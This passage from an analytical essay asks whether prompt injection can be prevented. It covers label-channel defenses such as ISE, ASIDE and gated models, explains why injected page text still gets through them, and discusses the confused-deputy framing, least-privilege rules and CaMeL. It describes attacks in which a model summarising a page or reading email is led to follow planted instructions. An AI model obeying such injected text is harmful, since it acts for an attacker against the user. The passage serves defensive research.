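The history of telephones and databases and the success of forged role markers are good evidence for the claim about shared channels. The claim about a single sequence is true of ordinary models, but only because they were designed that way. ISE, ASIDE and the gates all give the model a second input that labels every token, and an attacker can't change these labels by writing text.

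Next-token prediction doesn't require a model to process every token in the same way, and a model can treat labelled data differently from other text. In the ASIDE experiment, changing only the labels on the injected words nearly doubled how often the model followed those words.

The best-supported claim is that some input will always get past a learned distinction. Attacks still succeeded against all of these designs, including the gated model, even though the labels were secure. These experiments don't prove that every future design will fail, just as a low attack rate doesn't prove that a model is safe.

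A separate channel solved the telephone companies' problem because the exchange never had to act on anything the callers said, but a model that summarises a web page has to let the page shape its output. The gated model labels each token by where it is in the context, so the labels don't record where the information in the token's vector came from. A trusted token can take in information from the page in one layer, and later layers still treat that token as trusted. The model's own writing is also in the trusted channel, even when it repeats something from the page. Russinovich found a similar route in attacks that changed a detail of a legitimate action, where the model first copied the false detail into its reasoning.

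A second channel is possible and it helps, but the model still has no exact rule for keeping the page's information while discarding its commands. The argument is therefore wrong about the source of the difficulty. These results are consistent with David C's more careful claim that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Even perfect separation would not solve the case of the setup guide, where the user wants the model to follow some of the instructions in the data.

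If the model can't be made fully reliable, permissions outside it can still limit the damage. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He recommends a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to forward private messages, whatever instructions the email contained. CaMeL, a system that Shilov and colleagues describe, enforces rules on tool calls and on the flow of information even when the model is vulnerable. However, it does not protect the text of a response, so a web page could still bias the model's summary of it. Strict permissions also rule out some useful tasks, such as replying to a stranger with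 details from a private calendar.
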